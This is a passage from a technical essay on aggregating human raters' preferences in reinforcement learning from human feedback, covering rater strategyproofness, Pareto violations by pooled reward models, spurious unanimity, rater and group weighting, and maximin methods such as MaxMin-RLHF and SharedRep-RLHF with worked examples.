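Raters can gain by exaggerating under the sum rule and by seeming worse off under maximin. Rater 3 prefers B, which loses to A under the sum rule by 15 points to 18. If rater 3 reports 9 for B instead of 5, B wins with 19. If rater 1 reports every utility three points too low, the lowest utilities become 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so maximin switches from B to C, which rater 1 likes better. Rater 1 can even get A by reporting 2 for A and 0 for both B and C.

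Comparisons limit these tactics, since raters can't report a level. But raters can still exaggerate by answering with perfect consistency, which lowers their apparent noise and raises their hidden weight. Scaling each rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1 stops raters from inflating them all together, but they can still misreport the ones in between. In the example with E, B wins with 2.125 against 2 for A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike B and C as much as E, B falls to 1.625 and A wins.

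*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same lie can help a rater under both sum and maximin. Response $y$ has half a unit of each of two features, and response $z$ has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 values only the first feature, so $y$ is worth 0.5 to them and $z$ is worth 0.75. Rater 1 lies by claiming to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, which lowers their reported value of $y$ to 0.

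| Rule | Rater 2's utilities for $y$ and $z$ | Honest comparison | After the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 and 0 | $y$ wins, 1 to 0.75 | $z$ wins, 0.75 to 0.5 |
| Maximin | 0.5 and 0.375 | $y$ wins, 0.5 to 0.375 | $z$ wins, 0.375 to 0 |

The group can lose much more than the liar gains. In another of their constructions, one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that is worth a tiny amount to that rater and nothing to everyone else. The sum rule then picks a response full of that feature, and the group loses almost all the welfare it could have had.

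A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total with $k$ raters. The proof uses Allan Gibbard's theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must be a lottery between dictators and rules that only choose from two fixed options. Suppose each rater has a different favourite worth 1, everyone has the same second choice worth almost 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total of nearly $k$, but a dictator picks their own favourite, for a total of about 1. With enough options, a rule limited to two of them will usually leave out the shared second choice.

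The bound is less discouraging when the model's choices have more structure. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that utilities are linear in known features and that the model only chooses between pairs of responses. If the developer keeps only the direction of each rater's preference on each pair and lets the raters vote, raters gain nothing by exaggerating and the method is strategyproof. One such method follows a randomly drawn rater on every pair. It can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care a great deal and the majority slightly prefers the opposite. The losses were limited in the four datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues used, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and model responses.

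Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary pooled training approaches a method of this kind as raters become perfectly consistent. This is compatible with the finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which An and Du cite, that raters can gain by misreporting when the developer pools their comparisons, because the two results concern different uses of the reward. If the model chooses between two responses with the fitted probabilities, a false vote only hurts the person who casts it. But if the developer trains the model to write the response with the highest Borda score, a rater can lower the score of a strong rival to their favorite response by ranking that rival below responses they actually like less.

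Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a set of feature weights to each rater and taking the median weight for each feature, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. A rater whose weight for a feature is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. If the model can adjust every feature independently and the data are varied enough, the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. With exact estimates, only the sign of each median affects the policy, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. It therefore doesn't need a common scale, and it ignores how strongly raters care about each feature.

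They also state that the policy approaches the sum rule's policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This requires the median weight to match the average, which a skewed population can prevent. In the 70/30 population from earlier, the median rater prefers $y$ although $y'$ has the higher average utility, so the median method still chooses $y$ no matter how many raters the developer recruits.

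## Unanimity: what follows when every rater agrees

When every rater prefers one response to another, a developer can respect that preference without deciding whose gains matter more, and the unknown offsets and scale factors shouldn't matter. But an ordinary reward model can rank the two responses wrongly, even with unlimited data, and agreement between raters is sometimes a poor reason to choose a response.

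### Three strengths of the axiom

Strict unanimity requires the rule to choose only responses that are best for every rater, whenever such a response exists. It has no effect on prompts where raters have different favourites. Maximin can violate it through ties, and satisfies only the weak version from earlier, which applies when all the raters have identical utilities. The weak Pareto axiom requires the rule to rank any response $y$ above another response $z$ if every rater strictly prefers $y$. The strong Pareto axiom also requires this ranking when some raters are indifferent, as long as at least one rater prefers $y$ and none prefers $z$. A rule that satisfies the strong axiom also satisfies the other two.

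The sum rule satisfies all three, because the total rises whenever some raters gain and nobody loses. Maximin satisfies weak Pareto, because whoever is worst off under $y$ has even less under $z$, so the lowest utility under $z$ is lower than the lowest under $y$. But maximin violates strong Pareto, as its tie between B and D showed. It also treats (5, 5, 5) and (5, 9, 9) as equally good, and it would still rank two responses equally if 999 out of a thousand raters gained and the other stayed at 5.

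Leximin ranks (5, 9, 9) higher because its second-lowest utility is 9 and the other response's is 5. The same reasoning applies to any pair where one response is better for some raters and worse for none. Once we sort the utilities, each entry for the better response is at least as high as the corresponding entry for the other, and at least one is higher, so the first difference favours the better response. The drawback is that leximin violates continuity.

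Maximin's ties also affect training. Suppose the reference policy writes a response with utilities (5, 5, 5) 90% of the time and one with utilities (5, 9, 9) the rest of the time. Any mixture of the two gives rater 1 a utility of 5 and no rater less, so changing the mixture can't raise the lowest expected utility. The drift penalty therefore keeps the policy at the reference, and the model continues to write the worse response 90% of the time, although no rater would object to a change.

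### How a pooled fit can reverse a unanimous preference

Pooled fitting respects weak Pareto if the reward model can give every response its own score. A rater who prefers $y$ to $z$ is also more likely to pick $y$ over any third response than to pick $z$ over it. So if all raters prefer $y$ to $z$, $y$ has the higher Borda score, and the fitted reward ranks responses by that score.

Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate the score from features of the response. In the simplest version, each response has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

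$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle$$

A developer gets a model of this kind by freezing a pretrained language model and training only a final linear layer. All the comparisons must then share one weight vector $\theta$. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the fitted reward can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second.

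In a small example adapted from their construction, four replies to the grieving user have scores for religious content and warmth. Raters 1 and 2 value the two features equally, while rater 3 dislikes religious content and doesn't care about warmth. S is a version of R with slightly less religious content and slightly more warmth, so all three raters prefer S to R.

| Reply | Religious content | Warmth | Utility for raters 1 and 2 | Utility for rater 3 | Fitted reward |
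|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1.45 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1.04 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.52 |
| S | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 0.50 |

Suppose the raters always pick the reply they like better and compare each pair among P, Q and R ten times as often as they compare R with S. Minimizing the logistic loss then gives religious content a weight of 0.41 and warmth a weight of 0.11, which ranks S below R.

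The reason is easiest to see with S left out. The raters split two to one on every pair among P, Q and R, always in the order P, Q, R, and the best-fitting rewards for such data are evenly spaced. Going from Q to P adds a point of religious content and no warmth, while going from R to Q adds a point of each. The two steps can be equal only if warmth, which two raters value and the third doesn't mind, has no weight. Adding the unanimous comparison of S with R raises the weight on warmth, but S beats R only if that weight is more than half the weight on religious content.

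Both the sum rule and maximin rank S above R. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on the fitted reward lowers the odds of S against R by 18%, even though every rater would want them to rise.

In this example the developer could fix the problem by doubling the number of comparisons between R and S, but that doesn't always help. The theorem covers data in which every rater has compared every pair equally often. Its proof places near-copies so close to the original responses that the unanimous comparisons barely affect the loss. (The proof gives a wrong weight vector for the majority, but this is easy to correct.) The result holds for the logistic loss and nearly every other convex loss developers would consider.

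Ge and colleagues assume that each rater's ranking comes from some linear function, so any one rater's weights would rank all the unanimous pairs correctly. The linear form of the reward therefore doesn't explain the failure on its own, since minimizing the loss selects other weights. Halpern and colleagues explain that the loss falls with larger margins as well as with correct orderings. Comparisons that are frequent, or that involve big differences in features, can therefore outweigh a unanimous one.

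A learned reward can still violate weak Pareto if developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, as many do. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's preferences violates it in some cases. The majority result for $y$ is the same whether 51% or 100% of raters preferred it, so it doesn't show which preferences were unanimous and therefore must not be reversed.

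### Larger reward models and better-chosen comparisons

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the same failure occurs with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree, even with two features and three raters. Two of the raters care only about the first feature, and the third cares only about the second. In the data, responses with more of the first feature have much less of the second. The best-fitting reward matches the majority's preferences on these responses by giving both features a negative weight. As a result, a response that is slightly better than another on both features gets a lower reward.

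A higher-degree polynomial could fit these responses and avoid the mistake, so the construction uses more responses as the degree rises. For degree $d$ it needs $d(d+1) + 2$, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitably bounded parameters, and conjecture that the result extends to transformers of any fixed size. The proofs show that some dataset causes a reversal for these polynomials and small networks, but how often ordinary datasets do so is an empirical question.

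They also show how to restore weak Pareto for linear rewards by choosing the comparisons carefully. A linear model compares $y$ with $z$ using only the difference $\phi(y) - \phi(z)$. Suppose these differences all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. For a weight vector $\theta$ of a given length, a rater's share of the loss then depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and that rater's weights $v_i$, and it falls as the angle narrows.

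Now suppose every rater likes moving in some direction $x$ of length 1, so that $\langle v_i, x \rangle > 0$ for all $i$, but the fitted reward has $\langle \theta, x \rangle < 0$. Replace $\theta$ by its mirror image

$$\theta' = \theta - 2\langle \theta, x \rangle x$$

which has the same length. For every rater

$$\langle \theta', v_i \rangle = \langle \theta, v_i \rangle - 2\langle \theta, x \rangle \langle x, v_i \rangle > \langle \theta, v_i \rangle$$

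So $\theta'$ is closer in angle than $\theta$ to every rater's weights and has a lower loss, which means $\theta$ can't have been the best fit. (This is a slightly shorter version of their argument.) The guarantee covers the responses in the data and also those that nobody has compared.

Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before fitting. If the lengths vary, reversals can occur even when the directions are evenly spread, as Hollender and Kraiczy show. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder, because language models represent a response with hundreds or thousands of features, and the responses they write don't cover those features evenly.

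### Enforcing unanimity directly

Ge and colleagues propose a different remedy based on Copeland's voting rule, which scores each response by the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. Their method fills a ranking from the top. For first place, it considers only the responses that some linear reward could rank first while ordering every unanimous pair as the raters do, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed. The method satisfies weak Pareto by construction. When the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can express, the method also reproduces that ranking.

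With $m$ responses, the method can require solving on the order of $m^2$ linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. It also returns nothing if no linear reward orders all the unanimous pairs correctly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* shows how this can happen, using three responses whose only feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward must rank them in that order or its reverse, so it can't put the middle one first even if every rater does.

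The Copeland method also ignores how strongly raters prefer one response to another. In the 70/30 population from earlier, it picks $y$, as the other majority methods do, whereas the sum rule does not. It also requires knowing which pairs are unanimous. If 80% of people prefer $y$ and the developer asks only three people at random, all three will prefer $y$ 51% of the time. The method would then mistake a majority preference for a unanimous one and never reverse it.

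*Axiom Satisfiability* avoids the case in which no ranking is possible by adding a separate correction to each response's score:

$$r(y) = \langle \theta, \phi(y) \rangle + \varepsilon_y$$

A linear program finds the smallest total correction that orders all the unanimous pairs, and as many majority pairs as possible, by a chosen margin. But a new response has no correction, so only the linear part is useful after training. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for pairs it orders wrongly or separates by less than the margin.

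The researchers tested the linear parts on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted 500 groups at a time, using 768 features for each statement.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
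| Correction plus penalty on the linear part | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Reversals of unanimous preferences occur outside specially constructed examples, though they are uncommon in this data. These percentages cover only the pairs the researchers used for fitting, so they don't measure how often each method would reverse a unanimous preference about new statements.

### Fitting each rater separately

None of these remedies changes the sum rule, and none of them needs to. Suppose the developer fits a utility function $\hat{u}_i$ to each rater and adds them up with any positive weights $w_i$. If every fitted utility is higher for $y$ than for $z$, then

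$$\sum_i w_i \hat{u}_i(y) - \sum_i w_i \hat{u}_i(z) = \sum_i w_i\big(\hat{u}_i(y) - \hat{u}_i(z)\big) > 0$$

because every term is positive. The weights can be arbitrary, so it doesn't matter that steadier raters get more influence or that nobody knows the right units. Weak Pareto holds for maximin too, whatever the offsets. If the fitted utilities are linear in the features, their sum is also linear, and the developer still ends up with a single reward model of the same size. In the example, the raters' own weights are (1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). They add up to (1, 2), which ranks S above R.

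The reversal therefore comes from fitting one restricted function to everyone's comparisons at once. When raters disagree about a pair, any large gap in reward makes the loss high for somebody, so the fit has to keep the gaps small. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget that goes to the comparisons that lower the loss most. A single consistent rater imposes no such limit, so the weights can keep growing, and the loss approaches zero only if the function gets every comparison right.

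But developers often limit the weights themselves, for example with a penalty on large parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy show that such a limit can make the fitted reward reverse a preference even when there is only one rater. In the example, if we cap the length of each rater's weight vector at 1, the separate fits for raters 1 and 2 both put S about 0.007 below R, although both raters chose S every time. These errors don't cancel when the developer adds the utilities, because the fits for raters who judged the same pairs tend to have the same error.

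Random errors are less of a problem for the sum. Suppose 16 raters each prefer $y$ to $z$ by one unit, and each estimated difference has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Each rater's fit then has a 31% chance of reversing that rater's preference, so the 16 fits almost never all agree. The total difference is 16 and its error has a standard deviation of only 8, so the sum ranks $z$ higher just 2.3% of the time. The developer would usually be right to choose $y$, but couldn't tell from the fits that the raters were unanimous.

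Separate fitting needs enough comparisons from each rater, whereas pooled fitting can work with just one from each. Ge and colleagues mention separate fits as a way to fill in each rater's ranking before applying a voting rule. The same fits would also work for the sum rule or maximin.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

So far we have assumed that a unanimous preference deserves respect. Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that it sometimes doesn't. In his example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to its rich, fast-growing neighbour, which somebody else will pay for. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other group treasures that way of life, and wants the bridge because they think the country is too small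 to attract foreign business, so the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Everyone favours the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build it.

Mongin argues that a preference isn't a reason by itself. An outsider who wants to rely only on what the citizens think must look at why they want the bridge, and their reasons conflict. He calls such agreement spurious unanimity. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident.

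Raters can agree in this way too. Suppose a reply suggests that the grieving user talk to the hospital chaplain. Raters 1 and 2 like it because they expect the chaplain to pray with the user, while rater 3 likes it because they expect secular counselling. Each side would dislike what the other expects, and at least one side is wrong about what will happen. The comparisons record three votes for the reply but not the raters' conflicting reasons.

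Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and help the poor. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other. Mongin still denies that their agreement settles the matter. This version is less convincing, because nobody is mistaken about the bridge and both groups will get a result they prefer to the present one. If we reject their agreement anyway, we also have to reject the sum rule and maximin, since both assume that we only need to know how good each option is for each person.

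One repair for agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs is to respect unanimity only where people's tastes don't conflict. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe a 2016 result by Eric Danan and others that this weaker axiom still leads to a weighted sum of utilities. The developer then combines the raters' beliefs separately. In the earlier example, Jeremy and John agreed on the laboratory only because they disagreed about the weather. The two places have the same total, 4, in sun or rain, so with a single forecast for both men the sum rule ranks the places equally, despite their agreement. To apply this to raters, a developer would have to ask what they think a response will lead to and, separately, how good that would be, because a comparison mixes the two answers together.

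Kurata and Nakamura show that shared doubts can also be spurious. Ann and Bob are considering a reform that gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one situation, and the reverse in the other. The status quo gives each of them 0. Both think the chance of the first situation could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the chance is 80%, and Bob expects the same if it is 20%. Yet the reform lowers the total by 40 in both situations. If the group always respected this kind of shared reluctance, it would have to ignore some people's tastes, even though everyone considers the same probabilities possible. Developers who let raters answer "not sure" should therefore be careful about treating a unanimous "not sure" as a verdict.

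Agreement can mislead even when everyone wants the same thing. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that they know is mostly black, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. If both answer odd, each must have drawn a white ball and assumed that the other drew a black one. The observer can conclude that both balls were white, so both answers are wrong. If the two people heard each other's answers and tried again, both would switch to even. Raters who work alone and notice different things about a response could make the same kind of mistake.

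## Anonymity: individual raters, groups and weights

The sum rule and maximin both satisfy anonymity. But the developer still has to decide whether each column in the utility table stands for a label, a rater, a group of raters, or a user the raters represent. Giving every unit of one kind equal weight often gives units of another kind unequal weight.

### Labels, raters and users

Ordinary reward training weights all labels equally, so a rater who gives more labels has more influence. Suppose two raters always prefer $y$ to $y'$ and a third always prefers $y'$. With one label each, the fitted reward is higher for $y$ by $\log 2$. If the third rater labels the pair four times, $y'$ wins four of the six labels and leads by the same margin. If that rater swapped opinions with one of the others, $y$ would win five of the six. The swap reverses the result even though two raters still prefer $y$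 and one prefers $y'$, which violates anonymity among raters.

Real imbalances in how much data each rater supplies can be large. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that pooled training works like following a randomly drawn rater on each comparison. A rater's chance of being drawn equals their share of the labels, so each of those 20 crowdworkers would decide 4% of the comparisons on average.

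A developer can divide the weight of each label by the number of labels its rater gave. This makes raters equal if they all judge the same prompts, but if only one rater judged a prompt, that rater decides it whatever the weight. For *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of fairness judgments, researchers collected new labels because an earlier dataset had unequal numbers of labels per rater, and they wanted to control each rater's influence. To train good classifiers they had to add the older labels back, and could then control influence only on the most controversial sentence pairs. Weighting raters equally doesn't always change the result much. When Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much raters contradicted themselves, the average differed by less than a point depending on whether they counted every pair of answers equally or every rater equally.

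Whether raters should count equally depends on why the developer is asking them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for, as with InstructGPT, where OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its own labels. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority as representatives of the public, like a small legislature.

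If raters only extend the developer's judgment, disagreement among them is noise and there is no moral reason to treat them equally. If they provide evidence about a fact, the better-informed raters should count for more. The case for anonymity is strongest when raters represent other people. Coyne argues that they must then be a random or representative sample, since nobody elected them and they have no other claim to authority. But on this view it is users who should be treated equally, so a rater who represents more users should get more weight.

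### Three unhappy raters in a hundred

Suppose response V is worth 8 to 97 raters and 1 to the other three, while response W is worth 5 to all 100. The total utility is 779 for V and 500 for W, so the sum rule picks V. The lowest utility is 1 under V and 5 under W, so maximin picks W. Both choices satisfy anonymity, because they would be the same whichever three raters disliked V.

Maximin picks W whether one rater dislikes V or 99 do. Under the sum rule, each additional rater who dislikes V lowers its total by 7, so V wins until 43 raters dislike it.

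The sum rule therefore needs a pool of raters that matches the population of users, or weights that correct the mismatch. If the three unhappy raters came from a community that makes up 45% of users, the weighted average for V would be $0.55 \times 8 + 0.45 \times 1 = 4.85$, and W would win. Maximin needs at least one rater from every community, but the proportions don't matter. A random sample of 20 raters would include someone from a 3% minority only 46% of the time, and a sample of 100 would do so 95% of the time.

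### How the choice of groups changes the answer

Maximin methods for language models usually protect groups instead of individuals. They estimate a policy's average value to each group and maximise the lowest average. This is the sum rule if all 100 raters are in one group, and maximin over individuals if each rater is a separate group. For any other grouping, the result depends on how the developer divides the raters.

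Suppose the three unhappy raters belong to the same group of $g$ people, and everyone else in it likes V. The group's average utility for V is then

$$8 - \frac{21}{g}$$

With six people in the group, the average is 4.5 and the rule picks W. Adding two people who like V raises the average to about 5.4, and the rule picks V. This removes the protection, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Fixed groups, such as age bands or nationalities, violate anonymity among individuals. If the three unhappy members of the group of six swap utilities with three satisfied raters among the other 94, the lowest group average for V rises from 4.5 to about 7.8, and the rule switches from W to V. The rule treats the two groups equally, but an unhappy rater has more influence in the smaller one. A developer might accept this for a group such as speakers of a minority dialect, if a bad model would fail all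 of them on the same prompts.

Demographic groups are often a poor guide to what people like. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained a language model to predict individual raters' judgments of texts. For raters the model had not seen in training, adding their demographic attributes barely improved its predictions over using the text alone. If demographics predict so little of a rater's judgments, a group's average can hide a lot of disagreement inside the group.

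People also belong to several groups at once. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that developers can't combine overlapping groups as if they were separate parts of the population. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group avoids double counting, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, many of which would have hardly any raters. Brodkey and colleagues' method allows overlaps, and the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. However, it still needs about ten times as many comparisons to be as accurate for a group with 1% of users as for one with 10%.

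Developers can instead infer the groups from the raters' preferences. If two raters swap utilities, they also swap groups, so the choice stays the same and anonymity holds. The disadvantage is that a slight change in one rater's preferences can change the groups. Suppose we group three raters by which of two responses they prefer.

| Response | Rater $a$ | Rater $b$ | Rater $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
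| $y$ | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| $z$ | 4 | 6 | 9 |

If rater $c$ very slightly prefers $y$, $c$ joins $a$. The group averages are 8 and 2 for $y$, and 6.5 and 6 for $z$, so the rule picks $z$. If $c$ very slightly prefers $z$ instead, $c$ joins $b$. The averages become 7 and 5.5 for $y$, and 4 and 7.5 for $z$, so the rule picks $y$. A tiny change in one rater's opinion reverses the choice, and each time the rule picks the response that $c$ likes less.

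Inferring groups also requires information about the raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even averaging rewards over user types requires knowing at least which labels came from the same person.

### One rater can set the minimum

Maximin over individuals is vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose all 100 raters value V at 8, but each has a 1% chance of accidentally rating it 1. The chance that at least one does so is 63%, and maximin then picks W, so everyone loses three points. A hostile rater could cause the same loss deliberately. The sum rule would still pick V with 42 such ratings.

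Defenders of maximin can reply that a single rater can also ruin a total under the sum rule. In the construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, one rater does this by claiming to care intensely about a feature. A scale from 1 to 10 limits the damage, because no rater can move a total by more than nine points, but it does little to protect maximin.

A developer could ignore the five lowest utilities for each response and use the sixth lowest. This would stop up to five bad raters from lowering a response's score, but it would also ignore the three raters who sincerely dislike V. An anonymous rule that uses only the utilities can't distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs other evidence. Asking each low scorer again would help with accidents, but not with hostile raters, who can repeat the lie. If the accidental errors are independent, the chance that any rater makes the same mistake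 twice falls to about 1%.

Grouping dilutes a bad rating too. With only one unhappy rater, a group of three is enough for V to win, because V's average in that group is about 5.7. But grouping dilutes a sincere objection just as much. How worrying that is depends on the raters' role in Coyne's scheme. If they are judging a fact, an isolated low score is probably an error, though sometimes only the people affected can see a harm. If they are representatives, an isolated objection is a legitimate vote, and the developer needs a reason to discount it.

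Protecting sincere raters can also lower average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated policies for the Community Alignment raters that kept everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, and the loss came from protecting a small number of raters who would otherwise have fallen below it.

### Maximin for clusters of raters

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies maximin to groups that it infers from comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the number of groups in advance and start with one reward model for each. They assign each rater to the model under which the rater's recorded choices are most probable, refit each model to its assigned raters, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. They then train the policy, at each step finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the policy to increase that group's reward, with the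 usual drift penalty.

Swapping the raters' names doesn't change the clustering, so the method treats individuals alike in that respect. But it again pools the labels within each group, which gives members who provide more labels more influence over their group's reward. Comparing the groups' expected rewards also assumes that those rewards share a zero point, which can't be determined from the raters' comparisons.

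In a small experiment, the language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated raters. The majority, who supplied 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The maximin policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is encouraging, but the groups were not really in conflict, because a review can easily be both.

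The larger experiment, with the model Tulu2-7B, used groups with opposite preferences, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. With 60 users, half from each of two groups, the clustering put everyone in the right group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a single reward model on different mixes of users. When the groups were equal in size, it predicted 67% of one group's preferences and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's preferences and only 42% of the minority's. Averaged over the two groups, accuracy fell from 69% to 57%. Weighted by group size, it stayed at 69%, so whether the model got worse depends on whether we give equal weight to groups or to individuals.

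The next table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4, judging on each group's behalf, preferred to those of the original Tulu2-7B. In the last column, the first group of each pair is ten times as large as the second.

| Group wants responses that are | Maximin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a child | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Only for PhD students | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
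| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Very informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The minority clearly does worst when a single reward is trained on unequal groups. But the clustering used equal numbers from each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison for maximin. Maximin is ahead of it for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that maximin improves on a single reward trained on balanced data.

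### What the impossibility theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate maximin with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$ minus the drift penalty, and let $\pi_u^*$ be the policy that maximises $F_u$. The theorem gives a lower bound on the group's loss relative to $\pi_u^*$ when the developer trains on everyone's pooled labels. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

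We can calculate this loss exactly. The optimal policy for group $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_u/\beta}$, so the group's reward for a response is

$$r_u(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_u^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_u(x)$$

where $Z_u(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into $F_u$ cancels the reference policy and leaves

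$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_u^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This holds for every policy $\pi$, however the developer trained it. The loss is zero only if $\pi$ is the group's own ideal policy. If two groups have different ideals, any single policy must disappoint at least one of them, and that includes the maximin policy. The first step of the published proof would likewise apply to any policy. (The last step of that proof squares a distance without squaring the bound on it, so the printed bound is too strong, but the exact formula shows that the loss is still positive.)

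To compare the losses, suppose 80% of raters value $y$ at 1 and $y'$ at 0, and the other 20% do the reverse. The reference policy produces each response half the time, and $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | How often it writes $y$ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 64% | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Maximin more than halves the minority's loss but raises the average loss. To prefer it, we must already care more about the largest loss than about the average one. The theorem gives no reason to do so, but it does support giving different groups different policies where possible.

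If the theorem's measure of loss is the right one, it also suggests a slightly different rule, minimising the largest loss. This rule doesn't need a common zero point, because adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its loss. In the example of the grieving user, with each rater as a separate group and no drift penalty, the largest loss is 4 points under A or B and 2 under C. The rule therefore picks C, whereas maximin picks B.

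### When the worst-off group is small

Maximin in principle gives a group the same protection whatever its size, but the developer has to learn what the group wants from its labels, and a small group supplies few. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority's results got worse as its share fell. With their method, the two groups reached rough parity only when the minority's share was about 20%.

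Their alternative uses everyone's labels to learn a set of shared features, and then describes each group's reward as a mixture of them. If $B$ is the matrix of shared features and $w_u$ contains group $u$'s weights, the group's reward parameters are

$$\theta_u = B w_u$$

A small group's labels then have to determine only a few weights instead of a whole reward model. The researchers state an error bound that shrinks as the full dataset grows, whatever the size of the group. This seems too optimistic, since a group's weights can be estimated only from its own labels. If a group supplied no labels, its weights would stay unknown however much data other people supplied.

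They tested the method on film reviews and on answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In the mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions, but both gave some weight to correctness. The scores measure how well the trained policy served the minority. With the true rewards, maximin training scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

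| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped the smallest minorities in both tasks. In mathematics, separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the group then had enough labels and the shared features had become a restriction. The groups in both tasks also had a preference in common, so I expect sharing features to help less when groups have opposite preferences, as in the Tulu2-7B experiment.

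Mukherjee and colleagues also try to calculate how much data a developer needs to identify the worst-off group. They rely on a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy is most spread out. The lemma can't be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change whether that group is the worst off but never changes its ideal policy. Identifying the worst-off group therefore requires more than collecting enough labels.

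### Adjusting the weights during training

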